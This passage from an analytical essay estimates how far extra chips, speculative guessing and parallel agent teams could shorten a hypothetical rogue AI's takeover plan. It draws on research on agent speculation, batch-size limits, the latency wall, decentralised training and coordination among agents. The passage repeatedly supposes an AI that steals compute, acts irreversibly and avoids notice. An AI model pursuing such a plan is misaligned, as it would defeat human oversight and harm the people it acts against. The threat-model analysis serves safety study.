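where *r* is the time a real step takes and *g* the time a guess takes. With *p* = 0.55 and guesses ten times faster than real steps, the saving is 49.5%, compared with 32% for guessing one step ahead. The extra computing comes to about 2.6 times what the task would have needed without guessing. The agent never gets more than *r*/*g* steps ahead (ten, in this case), because by then the first real result has arrived and either confirms the chain or ends it.

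If enough guesses run in parallel, a correctly guessed step takes only as long as the guess, *g*, and a wrongly guessed step takes its full time, *r*. If a share *p* of the guesses are correct, the speedup therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however fast the guesser is. This is Amdahl's law with the share of wrong guesses in place of the serial share. The limit is 2.2 at 55% accuracy, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The speedup also cannot exceed *r*/*g*, however accurate the guesser is, because each guess must wait for the one before it.

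An agent would have to cover several outcomes at every step to escape the first limit, and the number of branches would grow exponentially. If each step can turn out in five ways, ten steps can turn out in 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 ways, and the agent needs one machine for each to be ready for whichever happens. A thousand machines can cover four such steps, and a million can cover eight. Following a single guessed path needs far fewer machines, but if each guess has a 55% chance of being right, all ten are right only 0.25% of the time.

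Both calculations treat the guesses as independent. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested guesses against recorded agent runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. With one candidate for the next action, the guess matched the recorded action 11.0% of the time. With 32 candidates, one of them matched 23.7% of the time. Independent guesses would have reached nearly 98%. Presumably a model that has misjudged where the task is going makes the same mistake in most of its candidates, so extra guesses help much less than the formula for *p*(*k*) implies.

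Chen and colleagues found that a guess at the next action was right 20.9% of the time. A chain of three guesses was entirely right 2.4% of the time, and a chain of five 1.2% of the time. If each guess independently had a 20.9% chance of being right, those figures would be 0.9% and 0.04%, so some stretches of work must be routine enough to guess as a block. But 1.2% is still very low, and five actions are a small part of a task with hundreds.

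Parallel branches save much more time when they are separate attempts at one step and only one has to succeed. Suppose a 20-hour training run has a 20% chance of producing a usable model. Trying one configuration after another takes five attempts on average, or 100 hours. Running twenty attempts at once gives a 98.8% chance of at least one usable model within 20 hours. This uses 400 hours of computing instead of an average of 100, but nobody has to guess any results. This is the best case for the takeover claim, because extra machines remove most of the waiting. The case is weaker when the results of each failed attempt would improve the next, since simultaneous attempts cannot use one another's results.

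### What coding agents have gained

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) began *TomasuLLM* by examining 212 recorded runs on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming tasks. An average run had 242 turns. In each turn, the model wrote a response and received the results of the actions in it. Tools such as compilers and test suites took an average of 9,315 seconds per run, or more than two and a half hours. Agents can already launch more than one action in the same turn, but they did so in fewer than 10% of turns, which saved only 54 seconds per run.

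TomasuLLM tries to overlap actions from different turns. A small model drafts the agent's next action, and another model predicts what that action will return, so drafting can continue without waiting for the real result. Each drafted action runs in its own sandbox, an isolated copy of the working files. The main agent makes all the decisions. When it asks for an action that has already run, the system checks that the action is the same, that the files it read have not changed, that the recorded result is intact, and that the action's changes still apply. The agent receives the result only if all these checks pass, and the system commits results in the original order.

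Yu and colleagues ran every task three times with the system and three times without it. The speedup was 1.31 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix reported faults in real software, 1.35 on 28 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 1.27 on 18 SWE-Marathon tasks. These speedups reduced the time taken by 21% to 26%. Seven of the SWE-Marathon tasks hit a six-hour limit, so for those the researchers compared how long each version took to complete the same number of actions. The SWE-Marathon results were almost the same with a different main model and a drafter retrained to match.

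With unlimited sandboxes, the estimated speedups rose only to 1.54, 1.67 and 1.32. This is close to a direct test of the claim that hardware removes the waiting, and for this design, unlimited hardware removes little more than a modest system already does. The main model still has to do all its own thinking, and some actions depend on earlier ones. Hiding all the tool time could give a speedup of at most 1.04 where tools took 3.6% of the time, and 3.84 where they took 74%. In the second case, the system reached 2.07.

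Longer chains would not have helped much either, because no chain committed more than four guessed actions in a row. On one set of recorded runs, the speedup was 2.05 with eight sandboxes. A replay estimate put it at 2.17 with sixteen and no higher with thirty-two. The drafting models used nearly as much GPU time as the main agent.

In the runs that Chen and colleagues recorded, 17% of tool calls lasted at least a second, and these took 97% of all tool time. A system could therefore guess most actions correctly and save almost no time. Their system, AOSpec, tries to pick out a slow action that is likely to come up later, such as a long test run, and starts it in a copy of the environment. It accepts the result only if the agent later requests exactly that action and the environment still matches the copy's starting state. AOSpec doesn't need to guess the steps in between, as long as they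 change nothing. It also predicts what slow actions will return, so that the agent can continue reasoning while they run.

AOSpec cut running time by an average of 11.8% across nine combinations of model and agent software when the main model took 20 milliseconds per token, and by 32.5% when it took one millisecond. The saving grows because tools take up a larger share of the running time when the model is faster. At ten milliseconds per token, the median run fell from 229 seconds to 204, and the time exceeded by only the slowest 1% of runs fell from 7,780 seconds to 4,449. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they cannot show whether a live agent would have acted differently.

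The replay estimates level off early as sandboxes are added, and going to 32 candidates barely doubled the accuracy of guessing. These systems are limited mostly by the quality of the guesses and the dependencies in the work, and more machines improve neither. Both teams tested their own systems, with no more than a few dozen branches at a time, so a much larger operation might find uses for branches that they did not try.

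### Speculation barriers

Some steps cannot run ahead of time because their effects are irreversible or their inputs do not yet exist. Yu and colleagues call such a step a *speculation barrier* and run it in its normal order. In their tests, barriers ended 14% of the chains of guessed actions, while wrong guesses about an action or its result ended 62%. The tests used programming tasks inside a sandbox, and a plan that involves money, other organisations and people would probably meet barriers more often.

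Irreversible acts are the plainest case. An agent can try five versions of a program and keep the one that works, but it cannot send five versions of an email to the same person and keep the one that gets a good answer. Ye and colleagues restrict speculation to steps that the agent can roll back or repair, and give deleting records and placing orders as examples of where careless guessing does harm. Some mistakes have a remedy, such as a refund, but the remedy takes time and the other party knows about it. (Even harmless discarded branches use machines, which adds to what somebody might notice.)

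Other steps wait for information that only the previous step can supply. Chen and colleagues note that a model can often predict the result of comparing two files from what it has already seen, but nobody knows the measurements from a training run until the run has happened. An AI waiting for a 20-hour training job can guess that the job will succeed and write the software that will use the new model, but it cannot use the model until the training has computed the numbers that make it up. Yu and colleagues treat a guessed edit to a program as a barrier for a similar reason. What the agent writes depends on what it has read, so the drafting model would be inventing the text.

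An agent can also prepare for other people's moves, as the chess player did, but preparing does not make anyone move sooner. In the online shop, some of the fast models needed only two or three seconds to guess a request that would take a customer about 30 seconds to type. A correct guess let the agent answer as soon as the request arrived, but it did not shorten the customer's typing time.

Suppose an AI has to send a supplier five messages, each of which takes the AI an hour to prepare and the supplier 24 hours to answer. If the AI waits for each answer before preparing the next message, the exchange takes 125 hours. If the supplier's answers fall into three kinds, the AI can prepare a follow-up for each kind during the wait and send the right one immediately, but the exchange still takes 121 hours. This needs only three machines, because each real answer rules out the other branches before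 the next round.

### Would better guesses change this?

These experiments mostly used small models to guess. AOSpec predicted results with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and TomasuLLM drafted actions with an 8-billion-parameter one. A far more capable AI might guess much better, and it could build simulators to rehearse steps it cannot yet take. The measured savings would then be a poor guide to what such an AI could do.

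There is some evidence for this reply. On one group of tasks, training AOSpec's small model on recorded runs raised the accuracy of its first guess about a result from 2.4% to 29.1%. Yu and colleagues tried four drafting models and found that better ones gave larger speedups, with no sign that the benefit was levelling off. The size of the benefit is unclear. According to their main text, accepting ten percentage points more guesses cut the running time by about 5% of the time taken without speculation, but the speedups in their appendix imply a cut of about 20%.

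These systems also keep a guess only if it leads to exactly what the agent would have done anyway. A rogue AI might not need such a strict match. It could keep any branch that was good enough for its goal, such as one that used a different search to find the same fact.

In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, a slow model adjusted a Linux setting every 10 to 15 seconds to make a program respond faster, and took about 200 seconds to find a good value. When a fast model also made provisional changes every second, the pair found a good value in about 13 seconds, at lower cost. The fast model could do this because a bad value did little harm and the effect of each change was visible within a second. The fast model alone settled on a worse value. The experiment involved only one setting, but the gain was far larger than with any of the exact methods, and it came from making more real measurements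 rather than replacing them with guesses.

If an AI is waiting for a long serial computation, simulating it faithfully is no quicker without a better algorithm, though an approximate simulation may be. For events outside the computer, a simulator can only work out what follows from what the AI already knows. TomasuLLM's model of its environment correctly predicted 65% of the results of committed actions. At that rate, ten predictions in a row would all be right about 1.3% of the time if the errors were independent.

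If a guesser could predict a slow, careful model's output with 99% accuracy in a hundredth of the time, it could almost replace that model. The gain would then come from the guesser's serial speed, not from the number of machines. This objection does not apply to waits for tools, where a model may well foresee that a long test will pass.

If guessing took no time, the earlier 25-day plan of thirty 20-hour steps would take nearly 12 days at 55% accuracy, a little over three days at 90%, and about 26 hours at 99%. Following one guessed path through the whole plan needs only about thirty times the hardware of a single step, so in this case accuracy matters far more than the size of the operation. If three of the later steps are speculation barriers, the plan would take about 85 hours at 99% accuracy instead of 26.

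## How much faster can extra chips train or run a single model?

Guessing cannot remove the 20-hour training run from the beginning, but more chips may shorten it. How much they help depends on three chains of steps in a neural network:

- *Layer after layer.* Each layer of a model needs the output of the one below.
- *Token after token.* A language model that is writing needs each token before it can work out the next.
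- *Update after update.* Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The model processes a batch of text, an algorithm works out how to change each of the model's *parameters*, the billions of numbers that make it up, so that it would have predicted the text better, and all the parameters change a little. The next update starts from the changed parameters.

A training text already exists, so the model can process all its tokens at once, though it must still compute its layers and weight updates in order. When the model writes new text, it must also generate the tokens in order, with each one passing through the layers in turn.

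### Four ways to divide the rest

Most of the arithmetic in a layer is multiplying large tables of numbers, and many chips can share this work. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide it.

| Form | What each chip gets | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and a share of the batch | Proposed changes to every parameter, once per update |
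| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few neighbouring layers | The output of its last layer, which goes to the next chip |
| Expert parallelism | Some of a layer's "experts", alternative sub-networks of which each token uses only a few | Tokens' intermediate results, which go to the chip with the right expert |

None of these lets a layer start before the one below has finished. In a pipeline of eight chips, a batch sent in one piece keeps each chip busy only an eighth of the time. Engineers therefore split the batch into smaller pieces and send them one after another. With *m* pieces and *p* chips, each chip is busy *m*/(*m* + *p* − 1) of the time, which is 90% for 64 pieces and eight chips. Newer schedules remove nearly all the idle time, but each piece still has to pass through every layer in order.

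Large runs combine these methods. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that the combination with the least network traffic for 16 times as many chips usually doubles data parallelism, doubles pipeline parallelism and quadruples tensor parallelism. Each chip then does a smaller piece of arithmetic and spends relatively more time moving data. In extreme cases, extra chips slow the work down. In *Tula*, Tyagi and Wang (2026) trained small image-recognition models on 8 and 16 GPUs. With a batch of about a thousand images, one model took more than twice as long to go through its training data on 16 GPUs as on 8.

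### Critical batch size

Data parallelism can shorten the chain of updates needed to train a model. With more chips, each update can draw on more text and so may improve the model more. The text in each batch is only a sample, so a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters. A larger batch gives a better estimate, but once the estimate is good, more text hardly improves it.

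McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed a simple formula for this:

gain per update = maximum gain / (1 + noise scale/batch size).

The *noise scale* measures how much the proposed changes differ from one training example to another. In this model it equals the *critical batch size*, the amount of data per update beyond which more data hardly reduces the number of updates. Suppose that a run with a batch equal to the noise scale takes 20 hours, and that the number of chips grows in proportion to the batch, so that each update takes the same time.

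| Batch size, in noise scales | Chips, relative to the 20-hour run | Share of the maximum gain | Duration (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9% | 110 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 20 |
| 9 | 9 | 90% | 11.1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 100% | 10 |

Whether extra hardware helps depends heavily on how large the batch already is. Raising the batch from one to nine times the noise scale uses nine times the data per update but cuts the number of updates by a factor of only 1.8. The run then finishes in a little over 11 hours and needs five times as much computing in total. No number of chips brings it below 10 hours. Extra chips help much more below the noise scale, where ten times as many shorten the run from 110 hours to 20.

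In experiments by McCandlish and colleagues, the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. The critical batch size ranged from 20 examples for a small image model to more than 10 million for other tasks.

### What newer measurements changed

The formula has not proved reliable for language models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, point out that its derivation assumes a simpler training algorithm than the one most developers use. They instead measured the critical batch size directly. They continued training a partly trained model with several batch sizes, for two billion tokens each, and looked for the largest batch that did no noticeable harm. For models with one billion and seven billion parameters, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million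 tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) accordingly treats the noise scale as a useful but inexact guide to where the gains tail off.

Merrill and colleagues then trained a one-billion-parameter model, increasing the batch size as the critical batch size grew. This run needed 43% fewer updates than a small-batch run and ended with a slightly lower *loss*, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text. A third run, which used a batch four times as large from the start, needed 75% fewer updates. Its final loss was about 0.1% higher than the small-batch run's, a difference that an AI that needed to move quickly would presumably accept.

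Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposed a law in July 2026 that treats the number of updates and the batch size separately:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*M*ᵝ + *C*/*K*ᵞ.

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *M* is the batch size in tokens, and *K* is the number of updates. The other letters are constants that Schaipp fitted to 246 training results. An unlimited batch removes the term with *M* but not the term with *K*, so reaching a given loss still takes a minimum number of updates.

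The law gives a best batch size that depends on the amount of training text and not on the size of the model. It is about 1.1 million tokens for a run on 100 billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run on a trillion, so the runs take about 89,000 and 242,000 updates. Ten times the data therefore requires only 2.7 times as many sequential updates. The earlier formula implied that the smallest possible batch always makes the best use of data, which does not match experience with current training algorithms. Schaipp warns that the new law predicts the best batch size well but is too inaccurate to predict the loss at other batch sizes. It is therefore unsuitable for estimating how far a rushed run could go.

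How large a batch can be without hurting quality also depends on the training algorithm. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre et al., 2026) compared the standard algorithm, AdamW, with two newer ones that take account of relations between parameters. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, the newer algorithms' results held up while AdamW's got worse. The largest models tested had 72 billion parameters and used experts, each of which sees only a small part of the batch (about 3% if each token uses 8 of 256 experts). This helps them tolerate large batches, so models without experts may need smaller ones.

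These results favour the takeover claim. The limits on batch size that looked firm in 2018 were partly due to the methods of the time, and a capable AI might find better ones. But training still requires a sequence of updates, and each update takes some time.

### The latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), could be if it had to finish in three months and chips were plentiful. They estimated that with 2024 chips and the usual links between them, *utilization*, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a run achieves, starts to fall above roughly 10²⁸ FLOP, about a hundred times the largest run at the time. Faster specialised links, which were already available, would have raised that threshold to about 10³⁰. Past the threshold, more chips still speed up the run, but each one contributes less because dividing the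 work more finely makes the chips wait for data.

Further up is an absolute limit, the latency wall. It follows from a simple product:

shortest possible time = updates × layers × delay per layer.

Even a tiny multiplication takes a chip about 4.5 microseconds, and sending the result to other chips takes a few more, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow nine microseconds for each multiplication. Their simplified layer needs four multiplications in sequence, two as text passes forward through the model and two as corrections pass back. That makes 36 microseconds per layer, or 3.6 milliseconds per update for a model with 100 layers.

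About 2.2 billion such updates fit into three months. At four million tokens per update, the model could process 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule of thumb for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a model with 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the full run would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that small errors in the inputs can change this total by a factor of ten or a hundred.

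More time allows both more data and a larger model, so the limit grows with the square of the time. If the batch size and number of layers stay the same, the limit for a 20-hour run is about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and utilization starts to fall at about 2 × 10²⁴. Training LLaMA-2-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. By this estimate, a sufficiently large and well-connected cluster could train such a model in 20 hours without wasting much of its capacity. The cluster would need about 12,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips if they ran at full theoretical speed, and more in practice.

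The wall has probably risen since 2024, because it also grows with the square of the batch size. Replacing four million tokens with the 17 million that Merrill and colleagues measured raises it to about 4 × 10³² FLOP. With Khona and colleagues' 100 million tokens, it would be above 10³⁴ FLOP, if such batches work for models of that size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph themselves calculated that faster growth in batch size would raise the wall far beyond any reachable training run.

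### Unlimited chips, limited time

The wall is a theoretical minimum, and practical runs are nowhere near it. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, October 2026) treats "infinite GPUs, finite time" as a separate case. It studies training on a limited amount of text, which the model must go through many times. An AI that wanted a specialised model might well have only limited text to train it on.

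When Min trained models repeatedly on the same billion tokens, large batches made them memorise the text sooner and predict new text worse. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did best with a batch of 64 text sequences, far below the 512 to 2,048 common for models of this size. The best batch size also depended on the time available. A larger batch on 64 GPUs gave the best result when there was time for 8,000 updates, but a small batch on 16 GPUs did better when there was time for 32,000. In the longer run, an AI that used all its chips to enlarge the batch would have ended up with a worse model.

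Min also extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens of text. Training it almost as well as possible would take about 340 million updates with a batch that suits 6,144 H100s. At an optimistic 2.1 seconds per update, that would take 22.6 years. Min calls the figure illustrative because the experiments stopped at 1.5 billion parameters and three billion tokens.

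Extra chips can also make each update faster while the batch stays the same. In Min's simulation, eight times as many GPUs made training the 1.5-billion-parameter model 2.7 times as fast, which would cut 20 hours to about seven and a half. For the 70-billion-parameter model, eight times as much model parallelism gave a speedup of 3.75 times, and dividing the model further gave no additional speedup. That would still leave the 22.6-year run at six years. The 2.1 seconds per update are nearly 600 times the 3.6 milliseconds on which the latency wall is based, so better engineering may make updates faster, but buying more of the same chips would not.

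The 22.6 years is the time needed to reach a nearly perfect result. An AI that needed only an adequate model could stop much earlier. Min found that larger batches are the right choice when time is short.

### The speed of a single copy

A model writing one answer cannot use a larger batch, because it generates only one token at a time. Several chips can still produce each token sooner by splitting the work of each layer among them (tensor parallelism).

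Take a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each and 80 layers. To produce a token, the hardware has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so a single chip needs about 21 milliseconds and writes at most 48 tokens a second. With *n* chips, each reads only its own slice, but the chips have to exchange results after every multiplication. At nine microseconds for each of two multiplications per layer, the delays add up to 1.44 milliseconds, and the time per token in milliseconds is about

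20.9/*n* + 1.44.

| Chips | Time per token (milliseconds) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.05 | 247 |
| 64 | 1.77 | 566 |
| 512 | 1.48 | 675 |
| Unlimited | 1.44 | 694 |

Going from eight chips to 64 makes the copy 2.3 times as fast, and going from 64 to 512 adds only 19%. Real copies on this hardware would be slower and would stop benefiting from extra chips sooner, because the toy model leaves out some of the work in each layer and assumes that 512 chips can exchange results as quickly as eight.

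A mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs fewer chips to get close to its maximum speed. That maximum depends on the number of layers and the delay in each. Halving the number of layers could double it, as could using chips with half the delay.

Guessing ahead also helps here. A small model can draft the next few tokens, and the large model can check them all in parallel in one pass. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of being right, a draft of four yields an average of 3.4 tokens per pass. Even an unlimited draft yields an average of no more than five, the 1/(1 − *p*) limit from the previous section, and drafting also takes time.

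So on H100s, this model can't reach one millisecond per token, the fastest setting in AOSpec's tests, unless it guesses tokens ahead. At 694 tokens a second, one copy could still write 50 million tokens in 20 hours, compared with 3.6 million at 50 tokens a second.

### Chips at many sites

All these estimates assume fast links within one data centre. Chips that an AI rented or stole in small lots might be at many sites with ordinary internet connections between them. Specialised links carry a message between servers in about a microsecond. If a message between sites took 50 milliseconds, and every multiplication in a 100-layer model had to wait that long, an update would take at least 20 seconds instead of 3.6 milliseconds, not counting the time to send the data. Tensor parallelism between sites would therefore be far too slow. Data parallelism is much less sensitive to this delay because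 the sites exchange results only once per update.

Chips training a single model can also share updates less often. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet, the largest run of this kind at the time. Each participating site had at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, and made 30 updates to its own copy of the model before sharing the combined change. It sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers, compressed to two bits each, and saved the rest to add to later rounds. This made each message more than 146 times smaller.

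| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Location of the chips | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Many sites | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Many sites | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Many sites | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Data centre | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did slightly better than LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which random guessing scores 25%, and somewhat worse on several other tests. The comparison is loose because the models were trained on different texts. Still, people can evidently train a fairly large model well over slow links. The run used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/200 as much as the largest runs of 2024.

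The compression was essential because a full set of changes to 72 billion parameters takes up 288 gigabytes, while the compressed version takes up about two. The number of tokens and updates implies that an average of at most about 25 sites took part. If each had a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a round of exchanges among 25 sites would take six or seven minutes, and communication would take about 17 days over the run's 3,700 or so rounds. Exchanging the full set of changes after each update would take 16 years.

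Training over slow links brings other problems. Fewer sites took part than Lidin and colleagues had planned for, so they extended the training schedule. Because anyone could join, they also needed a system to score each site's contributions and leave out bad ones. An AI that controlled all the machines would not need to guard against cheating, but it would still have to deal with machines that dropped out.

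Quality can also fall as the number of sites grows. *SPICE* (2026) reports that, when connections are slow, sending less data to more partners works better than sending more data to fewer. The first approach limits the loss of quality from adding copies of the model but does not remove it.

Smaller machines can contribute too. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a two-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on 16 separate GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a training run that volunteers with consumer hardware finished in 22 days, and that would have taken more than three months on a server with eight older data-centre GPUs. It also notes that pipeline parallelism suits slow links better as models grow, because the computation in each layer grows faster than the data passed between layers.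 The largest public run of this type it cites had 7.5 billion parameters.

Adding sites does not necessarily make a run finish much sooner. Each Covenant site processed about 390,000 tokens per update, so 43 sites would together reach the 17 million tokens at which Merrill and colleagues saw the critical batch size level off. If that figure carries over to sites that train separately between exchanges, further sites would mostly add data that barely improves each update. Min tried similar methods, hoping to keep the advantages of small batches while using many chips, and found no clear or consistent improvement.

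## Can a thousand AI agents finish a project sooner than ten?

Besides training a model, a takeover plan might include digital projects such as writing a large program or finding a better training method. An AI with spare hardware could set hundreds of copies of a model to work on these as agents. Unlike processors, which run a program that somebody has already divided up, agents have to divide the project themselves, avoid repeating one another's work, share what they learn and merge their results. Most of this takes longer in a larger team.

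Suppose a project has 1,000 agent-hours of work that divides freely, plus ten hours of planning and merging that doesn't. Amdahl's law covers this case, but it doesn't cover the time added if each agent must also spend one minute reading a report from every other agent.

| Agents | Planning and merging (hours) | Each agent's share of the work (hours) | Reading reports (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
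| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.15 | 110.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1.65 | 21.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 16.65 | 27.7 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 166.65 | 176.8 |

A thousand agents finish four times as fast as ten, but six hours later than a hundred. Ten thousand take longer than ten. The fastest team has about 245 agents and takes just over 18 hours. Adding more agents slows the project, whereas under Amdahl's law an extra processor may be useless but never makes the job slower.

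In this team everyone reports to everyone. A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) treats this number as an upper limit, because agents need not all be in contact. (The title refers to *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book on why adding people can slow a software project down.) If the thousand agents work in groups of ten, with one agent from each group reporting to a higher group of ten, no agent has to read more than 27 reports and the project takes under 11.5 hours. But most agents then work from summaries, which leave things out.

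Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has tried organising its agents both as equals and in a hierarchy. At first, equal agents coordinated through a shared file, where each locked a task to claim it, but they held locks for too long or failed to release them. According to Cursor, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. The company then switched to a hierarchy. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes planners and sub-planners that create tasks, workers that carry them out, and a judge that decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete. Hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code for one project this way. Fortune (2026) reported that such a team worked on a web browser for a week without human intervention. A large team can therefore keep working on one project, but lines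 of code measure throughput, not how much sooner hundreds of agents finish than twenty well-organised ones.

Agents that don't communicate also waste effort by duplicating each other's work. If 1,000 agents each pick one of 1,000 tasks at random, about 368 tasks remain undone while others get done twice or more. Copies of one model may do worse than random, because they tend to make the same choice when they have the same information.

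### Trammell's argument

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, makes a general argument about limits like these in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The argument is about the growth of technology over years, not takeover plans, but it applies to any research an AI has to do to carry out such a plan. Trammell's starting point is that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams doing identical work achieve hardly more than one team, because a second copy of the same blueprint is worthless. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results.

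The usual economic models of automated research assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, so they set no limit on the speedup from adding more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses such a model to argue that using AI to improve AI could set off rapidly accelerating progress.

Trammell adds a ceiling:

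effective research effort = the smaller of (raw research effort) and (the effort that current *parallelization technology* can use).

He uses "parallelization technology" to mean whatever lets researchers divide, carry out, coordinate and combine their work. One of his examples is the software the AI company Anthropic developed for running teams of agents. If the best available methods can use at most 100 agents on a problem, a thousand agents will achieve no more than 100.

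He illustrates the ceiling with the example of raising a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise the ceiling by letting them run many tests at once. But somebody has to build the simulator first, and that research has its own ceiling.

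In AI research, he sees two main causes of the ceiling. One is the time that experiments such as training runs spend on steps that must happen in order, which he thinks only better technology can shorten. (An AI can't skip the experiments by trying every possible model. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions, far too many to store.) The other cause is coordination. A million AI researchers need a million plans that don't overlap much, and they must learn from one another's results.

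Coordination may be especially hard for copies of one model, since they share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies may all overlook the same idea, and adding more of them doesn't help.

What the ceiling does to long-run progress depends on how fast it rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

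- *It rises at least as fast as effective research effort.* The standard models are then right, and progress accelerates as they predict.
- *It rises faster than the technology under study improves, but more slowly than research effort grows.* Progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- *It rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.* Automation may make technology grow faster, but the growth doesn't keep accelerating.

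He doesn't claim to know which case holds. He thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than an inability to use them, and that automating research will probably still cause a technological explosion. He writes that the quantity on which the cases depend "has barely been studied". He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed period. That would show the group size at which extra agents begin to duplicate work, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

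For a takeover plan that lasts a few weeks, the height of the ceiling at the start matters more than the three cases. Trammell gives good reasons to believe that a ceiling exists but doesn't estimate how high it is. If current methods can use a million agents on the problems that matter, the ceiling would hardly slow such a plan.

### What copies have in common

AI agents, however, should be far easier to coordinate than people. A new employee needs months or years to learn a field and then a company's way of working, while a new copy of a model starts with everything the model knows and can start with the same context (the text it is given). Copies can also pass code and experiment logs to one another directly. Trammell accepts this and expects the change from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time increase in the number that can work together. He also expects that developers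 could eventually train AI teams to think more differently from one another than human teams do.

In the project at the start of this section, if each report takes a second to read instead of a minute, a thousand agents finish in 11.3 hours instead of 27.7. The best team size rises from about 245 to about 1,900. That is less than an eightfold increase, even though reading is sixty times faster, because the number of reports each agent must read grows with the team. Planning and merging still take ten hours.

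### A job that divided well

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how they translated 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, loops that handed out tasks and had some agents write code while others checked it for mistakes. Up to 64 agents worked at once. After 11 days the new version passed the whole test suite on all six types of computer that Bun supports. The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

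He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so he has a conflict of interest. Some outside evidence supports his account. He wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had run on the new Bun since June, and Willison (2026) found that his own copy of Claude Code contained the version number of a Bun release that was not yet official. Anthropic also reports that its developers, each working individually, moved ten code packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines within a month.

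This job suited a large team unusually well. Every agent had original code to translate, so it didn't have to wait for other agents to decide what the new code should do. All the agents followed a written guide to translating each common pattern, which kept their choices consistent without discussion. Bun's tests, which made about a million separate checks, were in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new code without modification. Years of earlier work on Bun had settled most of the questions that a team writing a new program would have had to discuss.

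A thousand agents would have finished the translation stage of Bun's Rust rewrite much sooner than ten. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts this stage at about two days. Sumner's method used four agents for each file: one to write it, two to review it and one to make corrections. So 64 agents could handle 16 files at once and needed 91 rounds. If all rounds take equally long, ten agents handling two files at a time would have needed about 16 days, and a thousand agents about three hours.

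The project as a whole would still have taken about nine days if the other stages had gone no faster. Sumner writes that when the agents had finished translating, none of the code worked. They then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors, which took around 12 hours according to The Pragmatic Engineer, get the program to start, and work through the tests. In the first two days of full test runs, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On Linux the last ones took another day and a half. That is about 475 files a day at first and 15 a day at the end. The last failures were presumably harder, but with 23 failing files there were also too few separate tasks for 64 agents, let alone a thousand. (Sumner later counted 19 faults that the new version had introduced and the tests had missed.)

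### One giant task

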